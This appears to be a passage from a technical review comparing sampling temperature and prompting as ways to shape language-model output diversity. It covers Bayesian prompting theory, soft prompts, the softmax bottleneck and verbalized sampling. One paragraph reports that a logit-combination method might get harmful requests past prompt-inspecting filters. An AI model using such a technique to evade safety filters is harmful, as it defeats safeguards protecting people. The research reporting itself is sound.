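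Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared the variety of OLMo's output with that of its training data, which is public. They gave the model the first few tokens of passages from the data and compared its continuations with the real ones. In their main experiments, the continuations were only two to four tokens long. On their measure of effective variety, the real continuations scored 339 and the model's scored 297 under ordinary sampling. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 roughly closed the gap in entropy. But at that setting, 7% of the model's output fell outside the estimated range of the real continuations, and the output was less predictable to an independent language model than the real text was (average negative log-probability of 4.94 against 4.68).

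Wu and Farnia drew several continuations for each passage and reweighted them to increase variety while staying close to the model's distribution. Only 2% of the result fell outside the real range, a clear improvement. They also count its predictability score of 3.71 as a success because they treat lower as better. But if the goal is to match the data, 3.71 is further from the data's score of 4.68 than the high-temperature score was. Their experiment supports the claim that matching entropy is not enough, but it does not show that their method matches the data's distribution.

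Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked four small models to answer opinion questions as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two answers to the same question agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real respondents' answers did, in the median case. Some temperature would correct that rate of agreement. But if a model's favourite answer differs from the group's favourite, no temperature will correct that, because temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the answers. Training on real responses reduced the median total variation distance between the models' answers and those of respondents held out of the training from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. When the same models wrote computer programs, some were already more varied than human programmers, so raising their temperature would have moved them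 further from the human level of variety.

The effect of temperature also depends on the model. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured how far the outputs of several sizes of Qwen3 were from target distributions at temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the distance fell from 0.246 at a temperature of 1 to 0.151 at 5. For the smallest, it rose from 0.313 at 1 to 0.416 at 2. Training reduced the largest model's distance to about 0.1, lower than any of the temperatures tested did.

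### A real gain in coverage

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) makes the best recent case for a high temperature. They sampled solutions to HumanEval+ programming problems at twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model whose outputs had little variety after post-training. Pass@100 rose from 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8 to 91.0% at 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3. An evaluator who tried only the usual temperatures would have missed solutions to about 6% of the problems, which the model could find at a higher temperature with the same prompt and 100 samples.

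A temperature of 2.6 would have ruined the creative writing in the Llama experiment. Temperature values are not comparable across models, because doubling all of a model's logits and doubling the temperature leaves every probability unchanged. The more sharply peaked a model's probabilities are, the higher the temperature can go before the output degrades. Evaluators therefore need to search for the best setting for each model and task.

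Fithian and colleagues compared these results with a version of the model that they had trained to vary its solutions. At a temperature of 0.8, the trained model's pass@100 was 96.0%, five points above the best result from temperature alone. However, the margins of error overlap, and they tested the range of temperatures on only this one benchmark. The difference was clearer when they measured how much the correct solutions to each problem varied in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.072 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.175 at 2.6. The trained model scored 0.264, which the original model did not reach at any temperature tested.

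The solutions used for that training were even more varied, at 0.403. The original model had written them at a temperature of 0.8, in response to prompts that showed its earlier attempts and asked for a different approach.

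## What a prompt can and cannot change

Those prompts brought out more variety without changing the model's weights or temperature. One way to explain this is to treat a language model as a predictor that has to infer what kind of text it has been given.

### Working out the source

A base model's training text comes from many sources, such as court judgments, recipe sites and chess forums. Identifying the source of a text makes the next token easier to predict, so training rewards a model for using clues in the text so far. A prompt supplies such clues. According to the Bayesian account of prompting, these clues change how probable each source is, and the model's prediction is an average of the next-token probabilities for each source, weighted by how probable that source is.

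*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors simple enough for exact calculation. In one example, a program picks one of two coins at random before each training sequence. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.7. The predictor is given the flips but not which coin produced them, so before the first flip it gives heads a probability of 0.45, the average of the two.

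Now suppose the prompt is a single "heads". Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's starting probability by the chance that the coin would have produced the prompt, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of the 70% coin rises from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78. The next flip is therefore heads with probability 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.59.

| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Next flip is heads, temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
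|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Heads | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Heads, heads | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Without a prompt, the probability of heads is at most 0.5 at any temperature, but a prompt of a single "heads" raises it above that. At a temperature of 1, longer runs of heads in the prompt push the probability towards 0.7 but never past it, because no coin in the training data landed heads more often than that. Combining a prompt with a low temperature can raise it past 0.7, as in the bottom row, where it is 0.79.

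Small networks trained on coin flips come very close to this ideal predictor. The account describes a commercial chatbot less accurately, because nobody has a list of its sources and post-training has changed its predictions.

### Why some prompted distributions are beyond temperature

The coin example is one case of a general argument:

1. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the next tokens' probabilities.
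2. Some other prompt puts two of those tokens in the opposite order.
3. Therefore no temperature, applied after the original prompt, gives the distribution that the other prompt gives.

The conclusion still holds with truncation, which removes the least likely tokens without reordering the rest. It also holds for whole texts, because identical distributions over texts have identical distributions over first tokens. If no temperature matches the distribution over first tokens, none matches the distribution over texts. The conclusion may not hold for meanings, because different distributions over texts can express the same meanings equally often.

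The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many samples are needed to get a particular output. If the unprompted coin predictor generates sequences of 100 flips at a temperature of 1, about half of them will look like they came from the 70% coin. A few tries are therefore enough to get one such sequence, but the prompt is necessary to make nearly every sequence look like that.

The comparison is fair even though the two distributions follow different text and so, a critic might say, are answers to different questions. The possible outputs and the weights are the same in both cases. A prompt changes the text, just as temperature changes the exponent, and the purpose of the comparison is to find which distributions each change can produce while the other setting stays fixed.

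For a base model, the two distributions are also closely related. Someone could run the coin predictor with no prompt, discard every sequence that didn't begin with two heads, and look at the third flip in the rest. About 27% of the sequences would be left, and the third flip would be heads in 66% of them, the same as with the prompt. The model's unprompted output therefore already contained the prompted distribution. If a real prompt had 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, only one sequence in $10^{20}$ would match it, so prompting can produce a distribution that would be impractical to obtain by sampling without the prompt and discarding the mismatches. The objection is still partly right when the prompt contains the answer.

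Temperature can also produce distributions that no prompt can. Suppose the two training coins landed heads 70% and 90% of the time. Every prompt would leave the probability of heads between 0.7 and 0.9, but a temperature of 10 would bring the unprompted 0.8 down to 0.53. Similarly, a high enough temperature makes a language model's distribution nearly uniform over its whole vocabulary, and probably no prompt can do this, since hardly any training text makes every token equally likely. Sampling from that distribution produces gibberish, but an even spread over a few good options can be useful, as when temperature and truncation made a model name US states equally often.

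### When a perfect prompt exists

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ask when a prompt can make a trained predictor as good at a task as a predictor built for that task. By a task they mean a source of sequences, such as one particular coin. Write $P_{\text{pre}}(\tau)$ for the probability of task $\tau$ in training. A long enough prompt exists if the target is a single task $\tau^*$ and

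$$P_{\text{pre}}(\tau^*)>0$$

Training must have covered the task. As the prompt grows, it provides more evidence for the right task. Once that task's probability is close to 1, the predictor behaves as if it were the only task.

They trained small networks on coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The ideal predictor for these coins follows Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ flips. The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A six-flip prompt gives 2/8, or 0.25, if it contains one head, and 1/8, or 0.125, if it contains none. A 100-flip prompt with 20 heads gives 0.206.

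New flips also change the prediction more after a short prompt. If the next three flips all land heads, the prediction after the six-flip prompt rises from 0.25 to 0.45, while the prediction after the 100-flip prompt rises only to 0.23. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 six-flip prompts, and none made the networks match the ideal predictor for this coin.

**Mixtures of tasks.** Their second target was a mixture in which each sequence comes from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal probability. After 18 heads in 30 flips, the ideal predictor for this mixture is almost certain that it is seeing the 80% coin and gives heads a probability of 0.80. Laplace's rule gives 0.59. To close the gap, a prompt would have to make the values 0.2 and 0.8 both likely and everything between them unlikely. But after a prompt with $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of each value $\tau$ is proportional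 to

$$\tau^{k}(1-\tau)^{n-k}$$

This curve has a single peak, at $k/n$, so no sequence of flips can produce two peaks. Consistent with the theory, no prompt of six flips matched the ideal predictor in the experiments, but retraining all the weights produced a match.

The limit depends on what the model learned. If training used only two coins, a balanced prompt can leave both coins equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also construct predictors that read the prompt as a program, so a suitable prompt can turn them into any mixture in a chosen list. Language models may have a little of this flexibility. An instruction to pick one of two coins at random and then flip it describes the mixture as a single task, and their training text probably contains such instructions.

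If a task had zero probability in training, no prompt can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by zero. For example, a predictor trained only on independent coin flips would treat a long prompt of strictly alternating heads and tails as evidence of a fair coin, and would keep giving heads a probability near one half. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are new to a frontier model, because its training text is largely unknown and it can carry out complicated procedures described in a prompt.

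Most prompts narrow the range of plausible sources, but an unusual one can widen it. Suppose 99% of the training coins were fair and 1% always landed tails. After seven tails in a row, the predictor would raise the probability of an always-tails coin from 1% to 56%, making the two kinds of coin almost equally likely. Conditioning can therefore widen a distribution, which is what a prompt must do to get varied jokes from a model that nearly always tells the same one.

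### Soft prompts

A network converts each token into a vector before processing it. Someone with access to the network can skip the tokens and insert their own vectors, adjusting them step by step until the output improves. Researchers call these vectors a soft prompt, and they call a prompt made of ordinary tokens a hard prompt.

A soft prompt of six vectors succeeded on the single 20% coin, where all 64 hard prompts had failed. It worked for both a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older type that stores information about earlier input in a fixed-size memory. Genewein and colleagues tuned the vectors on sequences of 50 flips, and the predictions remained nearly as good for sequences of up to 200. On the mixture of two coins, soft prompts helped but fell short of the ideal, even with 25 vectors.

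They then tried soft prompts on untrained networks with random weights. The untrained Transformer came close to the ideal predictor, both for coins of random bias and for the mixture, but its predictions deteriorated quickly after 50 flips. Soft prompts had little effect on the untrained LSTM. Soft prompts can therefore do things that the Bayesian account doesn't cover, so a successful one may not show what a model had learned.

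### Why the best prompt can look wrong

Wenliang and colleagues find that the best prompt for getting 70% heads from the predictor trained on the 20% and 70% coins is all heads, rather than the more natural choice of a sequence with 70% heads. Ten straight heads leave a probability of about 1 in 276,000 that the coin is the 20% one, compared with about 1 in 340 for a ten-flip prompt with seven heads. The best prompt is the one that best rules out the alternatives, and a typical example of the task may do this poorly. A real 70% coin produces ten straight heads only about 3% of the time, so someone who collected examples of the task would seldom find the best prompt.

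When the target was a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which matched neither training coin, the share of heads in the best prompt had no clear relation to 60%. The length of the best prompt also jumped unpredictably as the researchers changed the number of flips to predict. Nobody could have explained these prompts without knowing what was in the training data.

Even an exhaustive search often failed to pick the best prompt. Wenliang and colleagues gave the search a limited set of flips from the target coin, tried every prompt up to a maximum length, and checked whether the winner was the best one. In some set-ups, a larger set of flips made the right choice less likely. Many prompts scored almost the same, so the winner depended on chance differences in the data. Choosing the second-best of several nearly equal prompts matters little to an evaluator who cares only about performance,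 but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to learn about the model by interpreting the winning prompt.

In another experiment, the choice of prompt had a clearer effect on performance. The researchers trained predictors on records of players choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. The players ranged from random guessers to experts, and each record began with eight choices and their results, followed by 300 choices by the same player on new machines. The best prompts showed a player who explored little and stuck with the machine that paid. Predictors given these prompts earned more than those given expert demonstrations, and could earn the same return with prompts a quarter as long. The explanation is probably the same as for the ten heads, since a player who sticks with the winning machine is easy to tell from one who guesses.

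Wenliang and colleagues also tested language models on film reviews, using prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to induce positive or negative reviews. Comparing the prompts on 250 reviews rarely identified the best one, and it took about 1,700 reviews to identify it half the time. The best prompt's tone did not always match that of the reviews it was meant to induce. An evaluator who tries a few sensible prompts on a small test set may therefore miss a better one that looks unsuited to the task.

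### What short prompts can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* uses prompt searches to show how far a prompt can change the ranking of tokens in a real language model, which has tens of thousands of tokens rather than the coin predictors' two. The paper defines the reachable set of a passage as all the outputs that some text placed before the passage can make the model produce under greedy decoding. The searches used three base models and passages from Wikipedia.

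| Target token | Share reached with prompts of up to ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. No temperature could raise the lowest-ranked of Falcon-7b's roughly 65,000 tokens above a probability of about 1 in 65,000. Among the tokens that the search for prompts did make most likely, the original rank had little relation to how long the prompt had to be. A token's low probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that no other prompt will produce it.

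The 54% that the search missed may still be reachable, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Each success concerns only a single token, and controlling a long answer means steering every step. An automatic search found the prompts using the model's internal gradients, so an ordinary user would be unlikely to write them.

Cheng and colleagues set a higher standard in their study of which values of a property, such as text length, a model can be prompted to reach. They call a model controllable over a set of values if prompting can get it to all of them from every starting text, and they found that current models seldom meet this standard even on simple tasks. They also point out that prompts are made of separate tokens, so the distributions that prompting can produce have gaps between them. Temperature, by contrast, can be adjusted continuously.

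### Limits inside the network

Transformers pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each layer, every position in the text divides its attention among the positions it can see, in shares that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, work out what happens when a prompt comes before the text. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share that position $i$ gave to position $j$ without the prompt, and let $a_i$ be the share that the prompt now takes. If the layer's other inputs are unchanged, the new share is

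$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

If "tomato" gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad" and 0.3 to "soup", a prompt that takes half the attention reduces those shares to 0.3 and 0.15. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "soup". The prompt also adds its own vectors to the average, so it can push the layer's output in a new direction, but it can't change which parts of the text get the most attention in that layer.

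Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences with prefix-tuning, which inserts adjustable vectors at every layer and so can do anything an ordinary prompt in the same place can. They trained a one-layer Transformer to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. When they retrained its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85% accuracy. With prefix-tuning it scored 0%, because it still looked for the smallest digits first.

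They trained another small model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) with nothing in the input to show which was wanted. The model got each task right about a quarter of the time, and a suitable prefix raised accuracy on every task to at least 90%. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix got the model to sort up and then add one, a combination absent from training, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy with a prefix was only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared. In a separate comparison on that counting task, a prefix scored 0%, while a small change to the weights with the same number of adjustable values reached 92%.

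These results fit the Bayesian account, in which a prompt selects among things the model has learned. They don't transfer directly to large models, which have many layers and far broader training. The equation holds only within one layer. The prompt changes what that layer passes on, so it can change attention in later layers, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes considerably altered attention patterns in large models, and that longer prefixes altered them more. This is compatible with the equation, but it makes fixed attention a poor explanation for prompting failures in those models.

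Short prompts are also limited because there are far fewer of them than there are longer answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens and $10^{94}$ answers of twenty. Each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not, so no ten-token prompt can do this for nearly all of the twenty-token answers. A longer prompt that spells out one of those answers may still make it more likely than not.

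Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits on prompting a Transformer with fixed weights. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average log-probability per token. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives almost the same answer to different questions of the same length that end in the same token. The researchers recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly in proportion to the answer's.

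That advice goes further than the theorems, which hold beyond some length but don't give that length for any real model. A small average change can also matter over a long answer. If the natural logarithm of the probability rises by an average of 0.001 per token, a 10,000-token answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Real models may be much easier to search than the worst case. Still, an evaluator cannot count on any search to find the best prompt, so a failure to draw out a capability may be due more to the search than to the model.

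### Limits in the scores

The softmax bottleneck also limits what prompts and temperature can do. The model computes every token's score from the vector $h$, which usually has a few thousand numbers, but the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose the vectors for four words satisfy "boy" − "girl" = "king" − "queen", a pattern that researchers have long observed, approximately, in word vectors. If the constants $b_i$ are zero, then after every prompt

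$$p_{\text{boy}}\;p_{\text{queen}}=p_{\text{girl}}\;p_{\text{king}}$$

In that case, no prompt can make the next word "boy" half the time and "queen" the other half. If those two words are equally likely, neither can have a probability above a quarter, because "girl" and "king" together must be at least as likely as "boy" and "queen" together. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because dividing the scores by $T$ is the same as dividing $h$ by $T$, and the equation holds for every $h$. A model can avoid the problem by using several tokens. For instance, it can generate "a" or "the" with equal probability, then "boy" after "a" and "queen" after "the".

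*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains why it is weaker than it looks. In principle, a vector $h$ with two numbers is enough to give the right top token the right probability, however large the vocabulary. A trained model can still contain tokens that no input will put first, but *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) tested many public models and found such tokens in only 13, all of them translation models. The bottleneck therefore restricts whole distributions much more than single answers.

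Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern over longer stretches of text. They built tables from up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. Each row held the scores of likely next tokens when one prompt was followed by each of the continuations. In trained models, weighted sums of a limited number of basic rows came close to every row in the table. The number of basic rows needed for a given accuracy seemed to stay about the same as the tables grew. An untrained model's table lacked this structure.

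The effects of different prompts therefore overlap heavily. Golowich and colleagues used this overlap to continue a passage without showing the passage to the model during generation. They ran the model on prompts of shuffled, meaningless tokens, added up the scores with suitable weights, and sampled from the total. The text clearly drew on the missing passage, although the researchers had needed the model's scores for that passage to calculate the weights. They warn that the method might get harmful requests past filters that inspect prompts.

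Despite the overlap, a few hundred prompts could still miss some of what a model can do. Golowich and colleagues measured the fit as an average over ordinary text, so a rare prompt with an unusual effect could depart from the pattern without noticeably changing that average.

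## Prompts and temperature compared on open-ended tasks

A request for a joke or a book review has many acceptable answers, so experiments on such tasks compare the variety of the answers as well as their quality. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) measured how much less varied models' answers are than people's. They compared readers' reviews of 742 books with reviews by five models, which reviewed the same books up to ten times each. The average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from 0 to 1 across books, while the average for Llama-2-chat was above 0.85 for most books.

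They then tried to widen the range. They varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, varied top-p, and asked for reviews in the voice of ten named people. They also tried a temperature that fell from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, which makes the opening more random than the rest. None of these changes restored the human range. But the narrowing was not always a fault. On programming problems, the models used fewer kinds of algorithm than human programmers did, but a larger share of the models' programs were correct and efficient.

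### Simulated populations

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, ran an early direct comparison of prompts and temperature. They wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a group of people in a psychology experiment. They used five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters each, and only one model in each pair had gone through preference training.

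In their first task, each simulated person named the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". They did this twice for each of 199 words, as human volunteers had done in an earlier study. The repetition separates how much one person's answers vary from how much people differ from one another.

The researchers created 150 simulated people in two ways. In the temperature condition, everyone had the same prompt, and the temperature was the model's default (0.7 to 1.0), 1.5 or 2. In the prompting condition, the temperature stayed at the default and each simulated person had their own opening text, which was either a persona (race, gender, home town, age and occupation), the first sentence of a random Wikipedia article, or such a sentence with its words scrambled.

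Changing the prompt and raising the temperature both increased variety. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.294 for prompts and 0.093 for temperature. The ratio between them depends on which prompts and temperatures the researchers tried, so prompting isn't necessarily three times as powerful in general. The scrambled and irrelevant sentences added more variety than the personas did. No model reached the human score of 15.82.

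The design favours prompts. With a shared prompt, all 150 simulated people have the same output distribution, so temperature can only make each person less consistent, not turn them into different people. An opening text stays the same for both of a person's answers, so even a nonsense text can create a lasting difference between people.

Noise alone can also raise the score. For each person, the score compares the distance between their own two answers with the average distance between different people's answers. It then averages the absolute differences over people and divides by √2. Suppose that every respondent is identical and answers "black" or "white" at random. The two colours are 100 units apart on the scale used, so one person's two answers are either 0 or 100 apart, and answers from different people are 50 apart on average. The difference is 50 for everyone, which gives a score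 of about 35, more than twice the human score. Some of the gain from temperature and from scrambled text may therefore be noise.

In the second task, simulated people judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a whale or a penguin was more like a finch. The items were ten animals and ten American politicians. A statistical model grouped the simulated people by their answers and estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each item. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored far lower, although a few without preference training reached the human level. Prompts and temperature had tiny coefficients, 0.019 and −0.018 respectively, so a higher temperature slightly reduced this variety.

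Two real people picked at random agreed on about half of these comparisons, and two simulated people agreed about as often or less. But the simulated people's disagreements seldom formed groups. A real person with an unusual view of a politician will probably give unusual answers to several related questions, whereas a simulated person's unusual answers were mostly isolated. The models also did not reproduce the greater variety of human views on politicians.

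Whether such variety is "meaningful" depends on its purpose. A writer looking for ideas can use a good one regardless of its source, but a researcher simulating a survey needs differences with the same structure as those between people. For the researcher, the success of scrambled text is a bad sign, because people don't get their views of "optimism" from shuffled encyclopedia entries.

### Asking for several answers at once

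Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling, a method in which the prompt asks for five answers, each with its probability. They compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five answers without probabilities, collecting 30 answers to each request with each method. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average difference between answers, from 0 (identical) to 100. Human raters also scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

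| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

In automatic scores averaged over several models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude, the plain list accounts for 59% of the total gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. The list's effect is ordinary conditioning, since a model that has just written the police-report joke is unlikely to write it again as the next item on the same list. The human ratings of stories are the best evidence that the probabilities add something, because raters saw almost no benefit from the plain list.

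The automatic score can miss repetition across lists. If a model produced the same five jokes in each of six lists, 83% of the pairs among its 30 answers would still be pairs of different jokes, so the score hardly distinguishes a model with five jokes from one with thirty. Counting distinct answers avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues did this for 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state", collecting 100 answers per question in lists of 20. Asking for one answer at a time produced 10% of the possible right answers, plain lists 64%, and lists with probabilities 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell only from 100% to 96%.

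For poems, they also varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling gave a better combination of variety and quality than either alternative, and changing the temperature could improve it further, so the two methods can be used together. The experiment shows that verbalized sampling beat the temperatures people ordinarily use, but it did not test higher ones. Fithian and colleagues found the best coverage of programming solutions at a temperature of 2.6, though with a different model.

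A prompt can also include a number that adjusts how varied the answers are. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers with probabilities below a threshold, its answers became more varied as they lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.001. This could work even if the stated probabilities were wrong, as long as the model treated a low threshold as a request for unusual answers.

### The taste for familiar text

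Zhang and colleagues call human raters' preference for familiar text typicality bias, and they measure familiarity by the probability that the base model gives to an answer. The reward that a rater's judgement implies for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\ln P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Preference training seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence from the base model multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The distribution that best balances the two is proportional to

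$$P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The second factor is the same for equally good jokes, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. If $\gamma$ is 3, a joke that was twice as likely as another in the base model becomes eight times as likely. Raters with only a slight preference for the familiar could therefore produce a model that nearly always tells one joke, and a better training algorithm would not prevent this.

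The estimate of $\alpha$ used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The estimate was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure familiarity and 0.65 with another. An answer that was more familiar by one standard deviation had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher rating for helpfulness. In four other collections of preferences, a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 rather than people supplied the judgements in one of those collections, so the bias may not be purely human.

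The estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clearly written answer may be both more familiar and more helpful. The units are a bigger problem, because the theory uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. If $\beta$ is 0.1, using 0.57 gives a $\gamma$ of 6.7, which would be a drastic narrowing, while using 0.0057 gives a $\gamma$ of 1.06, which would be hard to notice.

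Their measurements also suggest that raters are only part of the cause. They tracked the variety of poems through the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4. With requests for one poem at a time, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before any preference data was used, so typicality bias in ratings cannot explain that part. The demonstrations used in fine-tuning may also have been conventional, which would fit Karouzos and colleagues' emphasis on training data.

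With verbalized sampling, the variety score stayed at around 30 throughout. After preference training, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. These percentages measure only variety, so the poems may not be ones that the base model would have written.

### Whether temperature could undo the narrowing

If the theory is right, training has raised the base model's probabilities to the power $\gamma$, and a change of temperature could reverse this without a new prompt. Sampling at a temperature of $\gamma$ raises the probabilities to the power $1/\gamma$, which cancels the effect of training. Among equally good answers, this would restore the base model's distribution exactly, provided that the temperature applied to whole texts.

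The cancellation fails with the usual token-by-token temperature, as the earlier example of two opening tokens shows. In the base model, token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, and token B has probability 0.4 and one continuation. Suppose training with $\gamma=2$ sharpens the distribution over the eleven complete texts.

| Distribution | The text starting with B | Each of the ten texts starting with A |
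|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| After training with $\gamma=2$ | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| Then temperature 2 on whole texts | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Then temperature 2 on each token | 0.68 | 0.032 |

Training has made B the more likely first token, so no token-level temperature can bring it below one half. In general, the sharpened probability of a token $t$ is proportional to

$$P_{\text{base}}(t)^{\gamma}\sum_{c}P_{\text{base}}(c\mid t)^{\gamma}$$

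where $c$ runs over the possible continuations. The sum is small when a token leaves many possibilities open, as with A, where it is 0.1, and it is 1 for B. Sharpening whole texts therefore penalises openings that could lead in many directions. A token-level temperature of $\gamma$ undoes the power on the first factor but leaves part of this penalty in place.

The poem experiment varied only token-level temperature. Its result is expected under the theory, but it would also fit another explanation, in which post-training changes which answers the model ranks highest for reasons unrelated to familiarity. A sharper test would approximate whole-text temperature on the trained model and check whether the base model's variety returned.

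The theoretical argument for the prompt also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fully collapsed model gives one fixed response to each prompt. Asked for a joke, it always returns the same joke. Asked for a list, it always returns the same list, from which a user can pick with equal probability. Asked for a list with probabilities, it returns a fixed distribution, which could be the base model's own. Their proof constructs this last case by choosing a list whose stated probabilities equal the base model's. This shows that such a response could exist, but only experiments can show whether a trained model would write it. A list of five jokes also could not match the full distribution of a base model that can produce thousands.

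### Stated probabilities and actual draws

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim on American states. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet 500 times to name a state, and it said California 95% of the time. They then asked it to list every possible answer with its probability, and averaged ten of these lists. To approximate what a base model learns, they counted how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of web text. The KL divergence between these frequencies and the direct answers was 16.2, compared with 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.44 for an even spread over the fifty states.

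This comparison is between probabilities the model wrote down and answers it actually sampled. A model can know and write that California is mentioned more often than Wyoming, yet still answer "California" nearly every time. A user who wants the stated distribution has to run a separate program that draws from the list. The word counts are also a rough guide to how a base model would answer the question. Washington ranks third in them, presumably because the capital and the first president share its name. When the researchers counted the answers the models actually gave to the 40 questions, the probabilities helped much less. The average divergence was 14.4 for direct requests, 4.3 for plain lists and 3.5 for lists with probabilities.

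Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, studied the gap between a model's ability to state a distribution and its ability to sample from it. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, far smaller than those Zhang and colleagues used. It could usually name a distribution and its parameters correctly. But when a prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678, which no temperature can bring below one half.

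They tested it on 100 distributions from five families, such as the highest of several dice. They measured the total variation distance between the samples and the distribution described in the prompt, then subtracted the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance after the same number of draws.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 | 0.589 |
| Random text at the start of the prompt | 0.546 |
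| Verbalized sampling, best version | 0.518 |
| A single temperature of 2.76 | 0.514 |
| The best temperature for each distribution | 0.478 |
| Training on other distributions | 0.376 |

Verbalized sampling did no better than sampling at one well-chosen temperature. Both methods were tested under favorable conditions. Arabi and colleagues used the correct distributions to choose the temperatures, and their best version of verbalized sampling pooled ten lists and told the model which outcomes were valid. With Zhang and colleagues' published prompts, most lists were unusable and the error was about 0.95. Even the usable lists contained badly wrong probabilities, so drawing from them could not give the right distribution.

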